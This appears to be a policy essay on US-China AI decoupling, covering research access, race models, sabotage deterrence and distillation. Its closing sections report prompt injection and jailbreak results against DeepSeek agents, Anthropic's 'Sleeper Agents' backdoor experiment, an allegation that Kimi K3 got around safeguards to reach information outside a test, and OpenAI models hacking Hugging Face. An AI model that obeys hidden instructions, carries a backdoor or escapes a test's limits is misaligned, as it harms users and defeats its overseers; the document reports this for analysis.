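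China controls some hubs of its own. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) holds more than 90% of China's scholarly publications, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). On 1 April 2023, foreign users lost access to its dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that overseas users could no longer open the company registries of the financial data provider Wind and two similar services. Access to patents and procurement documents was also affected, according to investingLive's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

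Officials gave data security as the reason, saying that CNKI held personal information and important data on key industries (Ithaka S+R, *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*). The Journal's report added another motive, Beijing's alarm at what American think tanks had found in open sources. CSET acknowledged that the newspaper had named it as one of those think tanks. The studies dealt with the Chinese military's chip purchases, its use of civilian technology and the recruitment of scientists abroad, according to Schneider and Zhang (2023). In 2022, for example, CSET researchers identified 97 AI chips in military purchase records and found that American companies had designed nearly all of them. That finding supported tighter export controls, which gave Beijing a reason to make similar studies harder.

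Publishing the results of this monitoring led China to close the sources, but only partly. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg that they could still get Wind's other data, and in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), researchers said they had been able to continue working. In 2025 CSET published a study of more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024, so a good part of the procurement record was still accessible. But several CSET researchers argued in TIME that the loss of access would favour commentators who had never relied on much evidence.

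Both countries' developers are also showing outsiders less of their newest work. Mythos is the clearest American case. CTB with Zhou Zhou describe defences against copying, which also hide Claude's reasoning from foreign scientists who only want to study it. China's commerce ministry held talks with developers in the summer of 2026 that covered unreleased models. CAISI can't download those, and their developers may gain nothing from publishing test scores.

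### DeepSeek in January 2025: a failure of access or attention?

DeepSeek published a great deal about its work before it shocked anyone. In late December 2024 it released the weights of its V3 model and a detailed technical report. It reported that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at its assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which added reasoning ability to V3, again with its weights and a paper.

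Some people outside the industry had noticed that DeepSeek seemed to have trained a frontier model without the most advanced chips. Henry Farrell, co-author of the theory of weaponised interdependence, made this point in an essay that the blog New Savanna (2025) discussed on 15 January.

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for one day. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. The $5.6 million figure, which featured in much of the coverage, had been public for a month.

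Outsiders did lack some important facts, because DeepSeek had not disclosed how many chips it owned, what it spent in total or exactly what data it used. DeepSeek warned in its report that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated that figure as the full cost of the model. These gaps made the achievement harder to interpret, but they can't explain the timing of the shock, because investors knew no more about DeepSeek's total spending on 27 January than they had in December.

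Inattention explains the timing better. V3 came out the day after Christmas, and few investors or officials read technical reports from Chinese start-ups. Many also assumed that the chip controls had left China far behind. When DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American App Store, investors and officials could try the product themselves.

Nvidia's share price is imperfect evidence of what people knew. Some investors may have read about V3 in December and only later worried that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. If so, they changed their minds about Nvidia without learning anything new about China. The shares were back at record highs by the end of June.

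The failure was therefore mostly one of attention, and American officials have since become much quicker. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025, eight months after R1's release. It and the British institute published results for Kimi K3 within a week of that model's release. Investors seem to have changed less, since DW described K3 as the latest Chinese model to "rock financial markets". But closer attention would help officials little if Chinese labs stopped releasing models for them to test.

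### What open research reveals about military AI

Engineers can test a model to find out whether it analyses photographs accurately or plans a complicated task, but not whether an army has connected it to a drone, how well it works when an enemy jams its communications, or whether an officer must approve each strike. Those facts depend on military equipment, training and orders, and neither country's AI researchers normally publish that information.

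Research papers sometimes reveal part of what the other country's AI can do. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the military's main research academy, who had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to gather intelligence and support decisions. The paper showed that they had built such a tool, but not whether any military unit used it. According to the think-tank report that Huxiu translated, Chinese models can support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment.

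American knowledge of Zhipu shows the same division. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 thoroughly from its weights, but investigators have to piece together a company's military connections from contracts, personnel records and intelligence. The joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee has a separate annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, as well as a classified annex.

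China has more public material to study than the United States does. The Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, and in 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Department of War argued publicly over whether the military could use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Chinese analysts could learn from the dispute which limits the department wanted to remove, but not what it was doing in classified programmes. China's armed forces rarely have such arguments in public. When they displayed uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, foreign analysts could judge the aircraft's size and shape but not how autonomous they were.

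A research cut would therefore affect knowledge of civilian AI far more than knowledge of weapons. If Chinese labs stopped releasing weights, CAISI's results would be out of date within a year. Washington would still get most of its knowledge of Chinese military AI from military procurement notices, satellite images and espionage. But armed forces often adapt civilian models, so American analysts who could no longer test the best Chinese models would also be less sure what the Chinese military could adapt.

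## Does seeing less of a rival make surprise and conflict more likely?

A cut in research ties could leave both governments more exposed to technological surprise, meaning a rival's capability that appears sooner, or in another form, than they had prepared for. People who fear that this could end in conflict make an argument with four steps:

1. Papers, new models and personal contacts dry up, so analysts have fewer sources.
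2. Their estimates of the rival's AI become less accurate.
3. Officials plan for the worst case that the estimates still allow.
4. The government rushes poorly tested AI into use, or attacks the rival's AI project before it succeeds.

The first two steps are fairly likely to hold for civilian AI, unless spies and satellites make up for the information analysts lose. The last two depend on how governments act when they are unsure, and the evidence on that is mixed. In some formal models of technology races, rivals instead take bigger risks when they know more about each other.

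### What Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942

In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to try to stop colleagues from publishing on uranium fission. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, so publication continued fairly freely for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project. *Physical Review* later withheld papers relevant to the bomb and did not publish them until 1946 (APS News, 2024).

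Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. In 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, recommending that the Soviet Union build one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The Nuclear Museum adds that he also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project.

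Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and these reports increased the Kremlin's interest in its own nuclear scientists. But Flerov was right that the Americans had a project. They had failed to hide its existence, and had hidden only the papers that might have helped him judge its progress.

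Flerov could draw conclusions from physicists' silence because they had published so freely before. Silence from an AI lab is harder to interpret. Labs also keep secrets for commercial reasons, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4, so an analyst who notices that a lab has stopped publishing can't easily tell whether it is hiding something from a foreign military or from competitors.

The American bomb project fits the four steps better than the Soviet one does. American officials did not know how far German scientists had got, so they assumed that Germany might succeed. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives this uncertainty as part of the reason the project put speed before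 safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but some of his colleagues were still uneasy when they tested the first bomb. Uncertainty about Germany cannot fully explain the risks the project took, because it went on taking them after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### The bomber and missile gaps

American analysts overestimated Soviet forces twice in the 1950s. At a Soviet air show in 1955, foreign observers saw what looked like many new long-range bombers, probably because the same aircraft flew past more than once. Forecasts of a "bomber gap" followed, and Congress voted extra money for the US Air Force. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and found far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied.

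The "missile gap" came next. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when better intelligence corrected the estimate, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

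In both cases the estimates were too high. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles, so it had a reason to believe the higher figures, and Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe them too. Americans had few independent sources with which to contradict either. If they saw less of Chinese AI, their estimates of it could therefore rise as well as become less certain, since American companies and agencies can also gain from a rival that looks strong.

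Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the missile build-up on the mistaken estimate, and think it might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its boasts with evidence. But their own figures suggest that the error explains the start of the build-up better than its size. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead.

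Correcting the estimate was also risky. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead. A year later Khrushchev was installing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

Photographs could settle an argument about missiles because missiles are easy to count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is not easy to count. Tests of what it can do are also imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger, and each could enter a crisis expecting to win. A mistaken estimate of a rival's AI might also last longer than the missile gap did, because satellites can't photograph what a model is able to do.

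### When a wider error matters

Suppose a government will rush its own AI into use if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival is level or ahead. Its best estimate is that the rival trails by six months. The errors in that estimate are normally distributed, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of three months.

The rival has caught up only if the government's estimate overstates its lead by at least six months, or two standard deviations. The chance of that is about 2%, so the government does not rush. If it loses sources and its typical error grows from three months to nine, six months is only two thirds of a standard deviation, and the chance rises to about 25%. The government then rushes, although it has learned nothing new about the rival.

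In general:

chance that the rival is level or ahead = Φ(rival's estimated lead ÷ typical error)

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value, and the lead is negative if the rival trails.

| Best estimate | Chance with a typical error of 3 months | Chance with a typical error of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rival trails by six months | 2% | 25% |
| Rival leads by six months | 98% | 75% |

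In the first row, the government starts to rush once its typical error exceeds about 4.7 months. In the second row, the same loss of sources makes it less worried. The chance that it is behind never falls below 50%, so a government with a 10% threshold would rush however poor its information. But a government that would bomb a rival's data centres only if it were 90% sure of being behind would attack if its information were good and hold back if it were poor.

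The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on whether a country thinks it is ahead or behind. Published estimates mostly put Chinese models two to nine months behind American ones. Knowing less about the rival raises fear in Washington, while in Beijing it may leave officials less convinced that they are behind. If that is right, Americans have more reason than Chinese officials to worry about how decoupling would affect their own judgment.

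A country that races to build AGI may make its opponents more likely to race too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this as one reason for restraint.

### Schelling's burglar

The third and fourth steps of the argument often assume two opponents, each afraid that the other will attack out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar might, and the burglar may shoot because he can see that the householder is thinking this.

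Schelling wanted to know whether such fears really feed on each other when both people are rational. Say that peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Let *P* be the chance that the other side will attack even though it has no good reason to, through madness, accident or a misunderstanding. Then:

value of waiting = 1 × (1 − *P*) − 0.5 × *P*

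value of attacking = 0.5 × (1 − *P*)

With *P* at 20%, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Waiting stays better until *P* reaches 50%. If both sides know that *P* is below 50% for each of them, both can see that neither has a reason to strike first, and they have nothing further to fear. If *P* is above 50% for even one of them, both attack at once. In the book that reprints the paper, Schelling (1980) stresses that the danger either stays at its original level or becomes a certainty.

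He found two ways for fear to grow gradually. One is nervousness, which makes people shoot without having decided to. The other comes from imperfect warning systems and can trap even rational governments. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will tell its operators to treat more doubtful signals as planes, which makes a false alarm, and an attack by mistake, more likely. Its rival notices the increased danger and gives its own operators the same instruction.

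In a simplified version, each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus a fraction *k* of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 1% ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 2% when *k* is 0.5 and 10% when *k* is 0.9, but they never settle if *k* is 1 or more.

The only thing that stops fears from compounding in the first version is that both sides can plainly see *P*. A research cut could act through the warning systems rather than by hiding *P* directly, since *P* is about intentions and self-control, which journals do not cover. Cyber defenders have their own seagull problem, because an intruder who is only spying often looks much like one who is preparing an attack. If they no longer knew what the rival's AI could do once inside a network, they would have reason to treat more intrusions as attacks. Rendall and colleagues add that fears of a first strike could make a government quick to attack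 in a crisis, even if the fears were groundless.

Schelling concluded that a country may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, as a business partner might buy the other partner a padlock for the shared vault. The physicist Leo Szilard similarly suggested giving foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince an enemy that no attack is coming. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”* quotes the passage.

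### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the main theoretical challenge to the surprise argument. It is about rival teams of developers, but the same reasoning can apply to countries.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

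A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With two teams, the results are as follows.

When neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of µ ÷ 2*e* or 1, whichever is lower. A team that lowered its safety level further would take on a definite extra risk for an uncertain improvement in its chances.

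When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x* ÷ (1 + *e*), again up to 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks.

When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the other team divided by the enmity between them, *e*. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At any higher safety level, the other team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

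Averaged over all possible capabilities, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the two teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 23% | 30% |

The largest difference is between the first row and the other two, but decoupling cannot put the two countries in the first row, because the American government would still know a good deal about American labs after it lost sight of Chinese ones. A research cut moves the two countries from the last row towards the middle one. That makes the race safer in the first two columns and slightly more dangerous in the third, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners has more effect on who wins.

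The result depends on several strong assumptions: the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and nobody can attack, spy or negotiate. The only danger in the model is therefore an accident caused by haste. The result could hold even if seeing less of a rival made a frightened government more likely to start a war.

### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the first of these assumptions. In their model the better performer usually wins, but luck also plays a part:

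chance that country 1 wins = e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, *k* is a country's capability minus its safety level, as before, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. Countries are tempted to cut corners on safety only when the race is decisive. If two countries have the same capability and safety level, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one then lowers its safety level by 0.1, its chance rises to only 52% when *m* is 1, but to 65% when *m* is 6 and 88% when *m* is 20.

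Learning a rival's capability then has two opposite effects. Countries that find they are far apart in capability relax, because the leader feels safe and the laggard sees little point in taking risks. If they find they are close, they compete harder and drop precautions. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, the second effect is larger only when *m* is above about 6, so openness makes the race safer below that level.

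The researchers illustrate this with history. The missile race became dangerous because the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and had no reliable way to check. The space race shows the risk of public information between close rivals. American officials had not treated their satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and they launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

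Whether openness helps in AI therefore depends on how decisive the competition is. So far it has not been very decisive, since open models have matched the leading closed ones within months and no company has turned a short lead into a permanent one. On this evidence, the United States and China probably reduce the danger by seeing each other's work. That could change if AI systems took over most AI research, because a lead of a few weeks might then grow quickly. In that case the model would imply openness now and secrecy later, which is awkward because governments would have to recognise the turning point in time.

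Governments can also be unsure whether a technology is possible, not just how far a rival has got with it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) modelled two states that can either pause work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) or race towards it with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence could be built made a pause in each state's interest under a wider range of conditions, while near-certainty that it could be built encouraged racing. A published breakthrough could therefore speed up a race by showing that the technology is possible.

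Evidence from real people is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants choose repeatedly, in pairs, between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. People were more likely to take the risky option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also made them less careful. This suggests that seeing a rival act recklessly can lead people to do the same. But the researchers found these patterns after the hypotheses they had set out to test failed. They also let everyone see the opponent's choices, so their data cannot show whether people would have been more cautious without that information.

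### Warnings, and Beijing's reaction to Mythos

A developer that warns the world about a dangerous capability also reveals something about its own progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem with two labs. The first lab may find proof that AI can now do something dangerous. If it does, it can stay silent or publish a warning that would help defenders prepare. The second lab sees any warning and decides whether to speed up its own research.

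Advanced labs are more likely to find such dangers, so a warning suggests that the lab giving it is ahead. But advanced labs also lose the most if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and does not treat every warning as proof of a large lead. In equilibrium, a warning sometimes leads the rival to speed up and sometimes doesn't.

Rewarding labs for publishing warnings can make a rival speed up more often. In an invented example that uses Ding's formulas, labs report 20% of the dangers they find, and the rival speeds up after 50% of the warnings. If the benefit of reporting grows by 50%, labs report 30% of the dangers, but the rival speeds up after 75% of the warnings. The share of dangerous findings that lead to a faster race therefore rises from 10% to 22.5%.

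Ding's result depends on the rival having a real chance of catching up. If the first lab's lead were insurmountable, a warning would discourage the rival instead. Ding also finds that if a lab's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone, its warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident even though some of them speed up the race, so the result is not an argument for labs to keep quiet. That reduction may not hold if outsiders pay labs to report.

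Ding opens with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that Mythos, a model it offered only to selected organisations, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Readers in Beijing learned from this that an American company had a powerful hacking tool they could not examine.

The restricted model alarmed Chinese officials and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

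Those who want more visibility can point out that, in this case, Chinese officials were afraid of something they could not test. Those who worry about too much information can answer that the officials would have had nothing to fear if Anthropic had stayed quiet. The officials then considered new restrictions and agreed to talk to the Americans about AI incidents, and there is no public sign that they ordered an attack or put an untested system into service. The case therefore supports the first three steps of the surprise argument much better than the fourth.

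The effect on Chinese companies is hard to measure. AsiaOne gives it one sentence and names no company. Chinese developers had good commercial and military reasons to build models that find software flaws, and would surely have tried eventually. The announcement may have made them start earlier.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal for keeping the peace would depend even more directly on rivals being able to see each other's AI work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, since the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They expect threatened states to disable such a project before it is finished. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

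A government would start with espionage. It might then secretly tamper with the rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat alone would stop anyone from trying to build a superintelligence first.

For the threat to work, each government has to notice a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from ordinary ones. It must also believe that the other side can do the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes "sufficient visibility and sabotage capability" on each side a condition of stability.

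Dangerous projects are hard to tell from ordinary ones because they are rare. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres, and one of them houses a project its rival would want to stop. The rival's analysts have a 90% chance of flagging that site, and they wrongly flag 5% of the others. On average they flag about 3.4 sites, so roughly one flag in four is correct. If they lose sources and wrongly flag 20% of the ordinary sites, only about one flag in twelve is correct. A government that acted on such flags would mostly sabotage sites running ordinary services such as chatbots and cloud storage, and the victim would have good reason to see this as an unprovoked attack.

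Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to reduce this danger. They think the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections, because a country that lets inspectors in can prove that a data centre is harmless. They compare the inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect sites and report only whether each one was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

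A research cut would leave much of this visibility in place. Satellites can still find data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that spies could get into most AI companies by exploiting a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. But satellites show a project's size, not its efficiency. If a lab found a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power, its data centre would look ordinary from above. A cut would take away the papers in which researchers have often announced such methods.

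Visibility also carries a risk here, because a government can use the same information to judge a rival's project and to attack it. A government that knows exactly where and when a training run will take place can more easily wreck it. Under MAIM, this vulnerability is an advantage, since the project's owner is supposed to fear an attack. But it is reassuring only if both governments stay calm and agree on which projects are intolerable.

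Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024 in which players took the parts of governments and AI companies (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024). The races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, and players stole model weights or algorithms in nearly every game. These are the organisers' impressions rather than findings from a controlled study, and players face no real consequences for starting a war. The losing side must at least have believed it was losing, so the games are better evidence that fear of falling behind leads to conflict than that fear of the unknown does.

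### Surprise about capability, timing and intention

A rival can surprise a government in three ways, and a research cut does not affect them equally.

| Surprise about | Example | What gives warning | Effect of a research cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the rival's systems can do | The missile gap, when American estimates were far too high | Tests of models, papers, espionage | Large for civilian AI |
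| Timing: when a new capability arrives | Sputnik, when Americans knew of the programme but not how far it had got | Papers on new methods, data on chips and data centres | Moderate to large |
| Intention: what the rival means to do with it | Chinese fears of how Washington might use Mythos | Diplomacy, military orders, espionage | Small |

Estimates of Chinese capability would suffer most. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, American testers would have to rely on spies, the developers' boasts and whatever access the developers allowed. American analysts had roughly the same sources on Soviet missiles in 1957.

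A cutoff would also give governments less warning of a rival's advances. Researchers usually describe a method before others have built many products with it, which gives governments some time to prepare. DeepSeek's V3 report gave such a warning before the panic of January 2025, though few people noticed. Commercial secrecy has already shortened this warning time.

Papers on training methods contain almost no information about whether a government plans to attack, so a research cut would change knowledge of intentions the least. The householder and the burglar most need to know each other's intentions. The indirect effect could still be serious, because an official who can't tell what a rival's AI can do may assume that it can do a great deal, and then wonder why the rival is hiding it.

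## Which ties do people want to cut, and which to keep?

Almost everyone in the debate wants to cut some ties between American and Chinese AI and keep others. They disagree mainly about what a government should do when it can't tell whether a tie is harmful.

### Three positions in Washington

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, S.321, comes closest to full separation. When he introduced it, Hawley argued that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would eventually help China against the United States. Supporters of such a broad ban reasonably argue that officials who review projects one at a time will approve some that later prove useful to the Chinese military, because the same method for recognising objects in photographs can help a self-driving car or a drone. A complete ban would avoid that mistake, but it would also stop harmless projects, which would probably harm American science at least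 as much as Chinese science.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, favoured selective restriction, which he called "small yard, high fence". The government chooses a few technologies of military importance and guards them strictly. This approach suits advanced chips, which few companies can make, but not published papers, which anyone can copy. Dario Amodei's preference for controls based on a model's capability is another version. The list of restricted technologies is hard to keep short because each addition closes a real gap, and there is no obvious place to stop. Within two and a half years of the first chip controls, Washington had added slower chips, memory and investment.

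Others want to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in July 2026 that the government should create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around them, according to *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. This would cost the government very little. But companies couldn't challenge informal pressure in court, and those that kept using Chinese models would have more reason to hide it.

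The third position is to keep most ties and add safeguards. Brookings' *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?*, written soon after the first chip controls, recommends weighing the risks and benefits of each kind of cooperation. It describes serious risks, including China's use of AI to monitor its Uyghur minority and its illicit acquisition of foreign technology, but predicts that such reviews will often favour changing a research tie over ending it. It also recommends that governments consult universities and companies, which know more about what a project involves. Governments should also act together with allies, the paper argues, because Chinese researchers can often work with Europeans if only the United States imposes a restriction.

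Selective restriction and openness with safeguards can lead to the same decision. Under either policy, officials would probably block a joint project with a Chinese weapons laboratory and allow one on translating medical records. The policies differ in unclear cases, where the Brookings approach would require officials to show that a tie does more harm than good before they cut it.

### Chinese views are divided too

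Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that China should become self-reliant in AI, with hardware and software under its own control. His government also wants foreigners to adopt Chinese models. The draft export controls of October 2026 are meant to serve both aims. They would grant automatic licences for most open releases and prohibit exports of a few military and security systems.

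Chinese officials also have a defensive reason to talk to Americans. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a May 2026 forum from Stanford's DigiChina, one contributor wrote that Beijing feared American companies would build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving its telephone networks and logistics exposed. The contributor expected Beijing to deploy AI agents faster, because it saw them as a chance to overtake the United States, but also to seek rules for them.

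Several Chinese experts defend open models. Chen Jing, of a technology strategy think tank, told Gao and Huang that sanctions on open-source AI are technically unworkable because so many people already hold copies. Chen thinks Washington is therefore trying "soft decoupling", using security reports and public criticism to scare companies away. Researchers led by Wang Shouyang at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made a similar argument in the same article. Ball's remarks suggest that some Americans do want soft decoupling, though the complaint also suits Chinese companies that want foreign customers.

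Chinese openness is also selective. Beijing restricts access to research databases and travel by engineers, so foreign analysts can test a Chinese model more easily than they can find out who built it or which agencies use it.

### What the two House chairs recommended

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the joint report that followed their inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor.

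The chairs called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. According to Smalley's account of the report, they recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

The best argument for cutting ties early is that replacing technology already in use can take years. Congress ordered the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2020 and was still adding money for the work in December 2024. Models are easier to replace, but a company that has built dozens of products around one would still need time to test a substitute.

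The inquiry showed that American companies depend on Chinese models more than they had disclosed. That is evidence of exposure, but it doesn't establish whether the models have harmed anyone. The public can't judge part of the chairs' case because it is in a classified annex.

Under the recommendations, the United States would lose little visibility into Chinese models. Engineers outside government and sensitive infrastructure could keep using the models and reporting what they found, and federal testers could still download the weights. In July 2026, Tal Feldman, who has built AI models for the US government, proposed the milder step of labeling any product based on a Chinese model. Labels would address the chairs' complaint that such use is hard to track, but they would depend on companies telling the truth.

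### How much did Chinese labs copy?

Anthropic published the most detailed accusation of distillation in February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and information from other firms, and outsiders can't check most of that evidence.

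If Anthropic is right, someone broke its terms on a large scale. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers, though it acknowledged in the *Nature* version of its R1 paper that its web data might contain some.

DeepSeek's experiments are the best public evidence of how well the method can work. DeepSeek tested two ways of teaching mathematics to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American competition after learning by trial and error, and 72.6% after learning from R1's answers. R1 itself solved 79.8%. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for training on R1's answers, so the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot would be enough to matter.

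The smaller model improved greatly but still performed worse than its teacher. Distillation therefore seems to explain how Chinese labs stay close to the frontier better than it explains how they might pass it. The experiment can't show what share of any Chinese lab's progress came from American models, and no public study has measured that.

Wang's team objects that Americans distinguished between "legitimate" and "illicit" distillation to justify restrictions. Distillation is not an offence in itself, but a lab that opens thousands of accounts under false names knows that the model's owner would refuse permission.

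A wider cut would do little to stop the copying. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers when the copying happened, so the copiers were evading an existing restriction. Better identity checks would help more, as would an arrangement for American labs to share the signs of a fraudulent account. A ban on Americans using Chinese models would not stop the false accounts. It might reduce the reward for copying by closing the American market, but Chinese labs could still sell to everyone else.

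### Security flaws and the search for backdoors

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found serious weaknesses. Testers hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were reading, and agents based on DeepSeek's best model were on average 12 times as likely to obey them as agents based on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

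CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code for some groups. Its code had serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests and about 27% of tests in which the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have produced this behaviour by accident.

Some American officials fear a deliberate backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a developer can trigger later. Researchers at Anthropic built one for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese lab has done the same, but a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor, because the tester may never try the right trigger.

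Gao and Huang also mention an allegation by the firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3 got around safeguards and reached information outside a test. OpenAI's models did something worse when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a developer's nationality explains little about this kind of risk.

How much a ban would help depends on the flaw:

- **Data sent to China:** A ban on DeepSeek's app would stop this, though companies that run the weights themselves already avoid it.
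- **Agents that obey hidden instructions:** A ban would protect companies that would otherwise use a weak model. They could also limit what their agents are allowed to do, which they need to do with American models anyway.
- **Help for criminals:** A ban would have almost no effect, because criminals can keep a downloaded copy.
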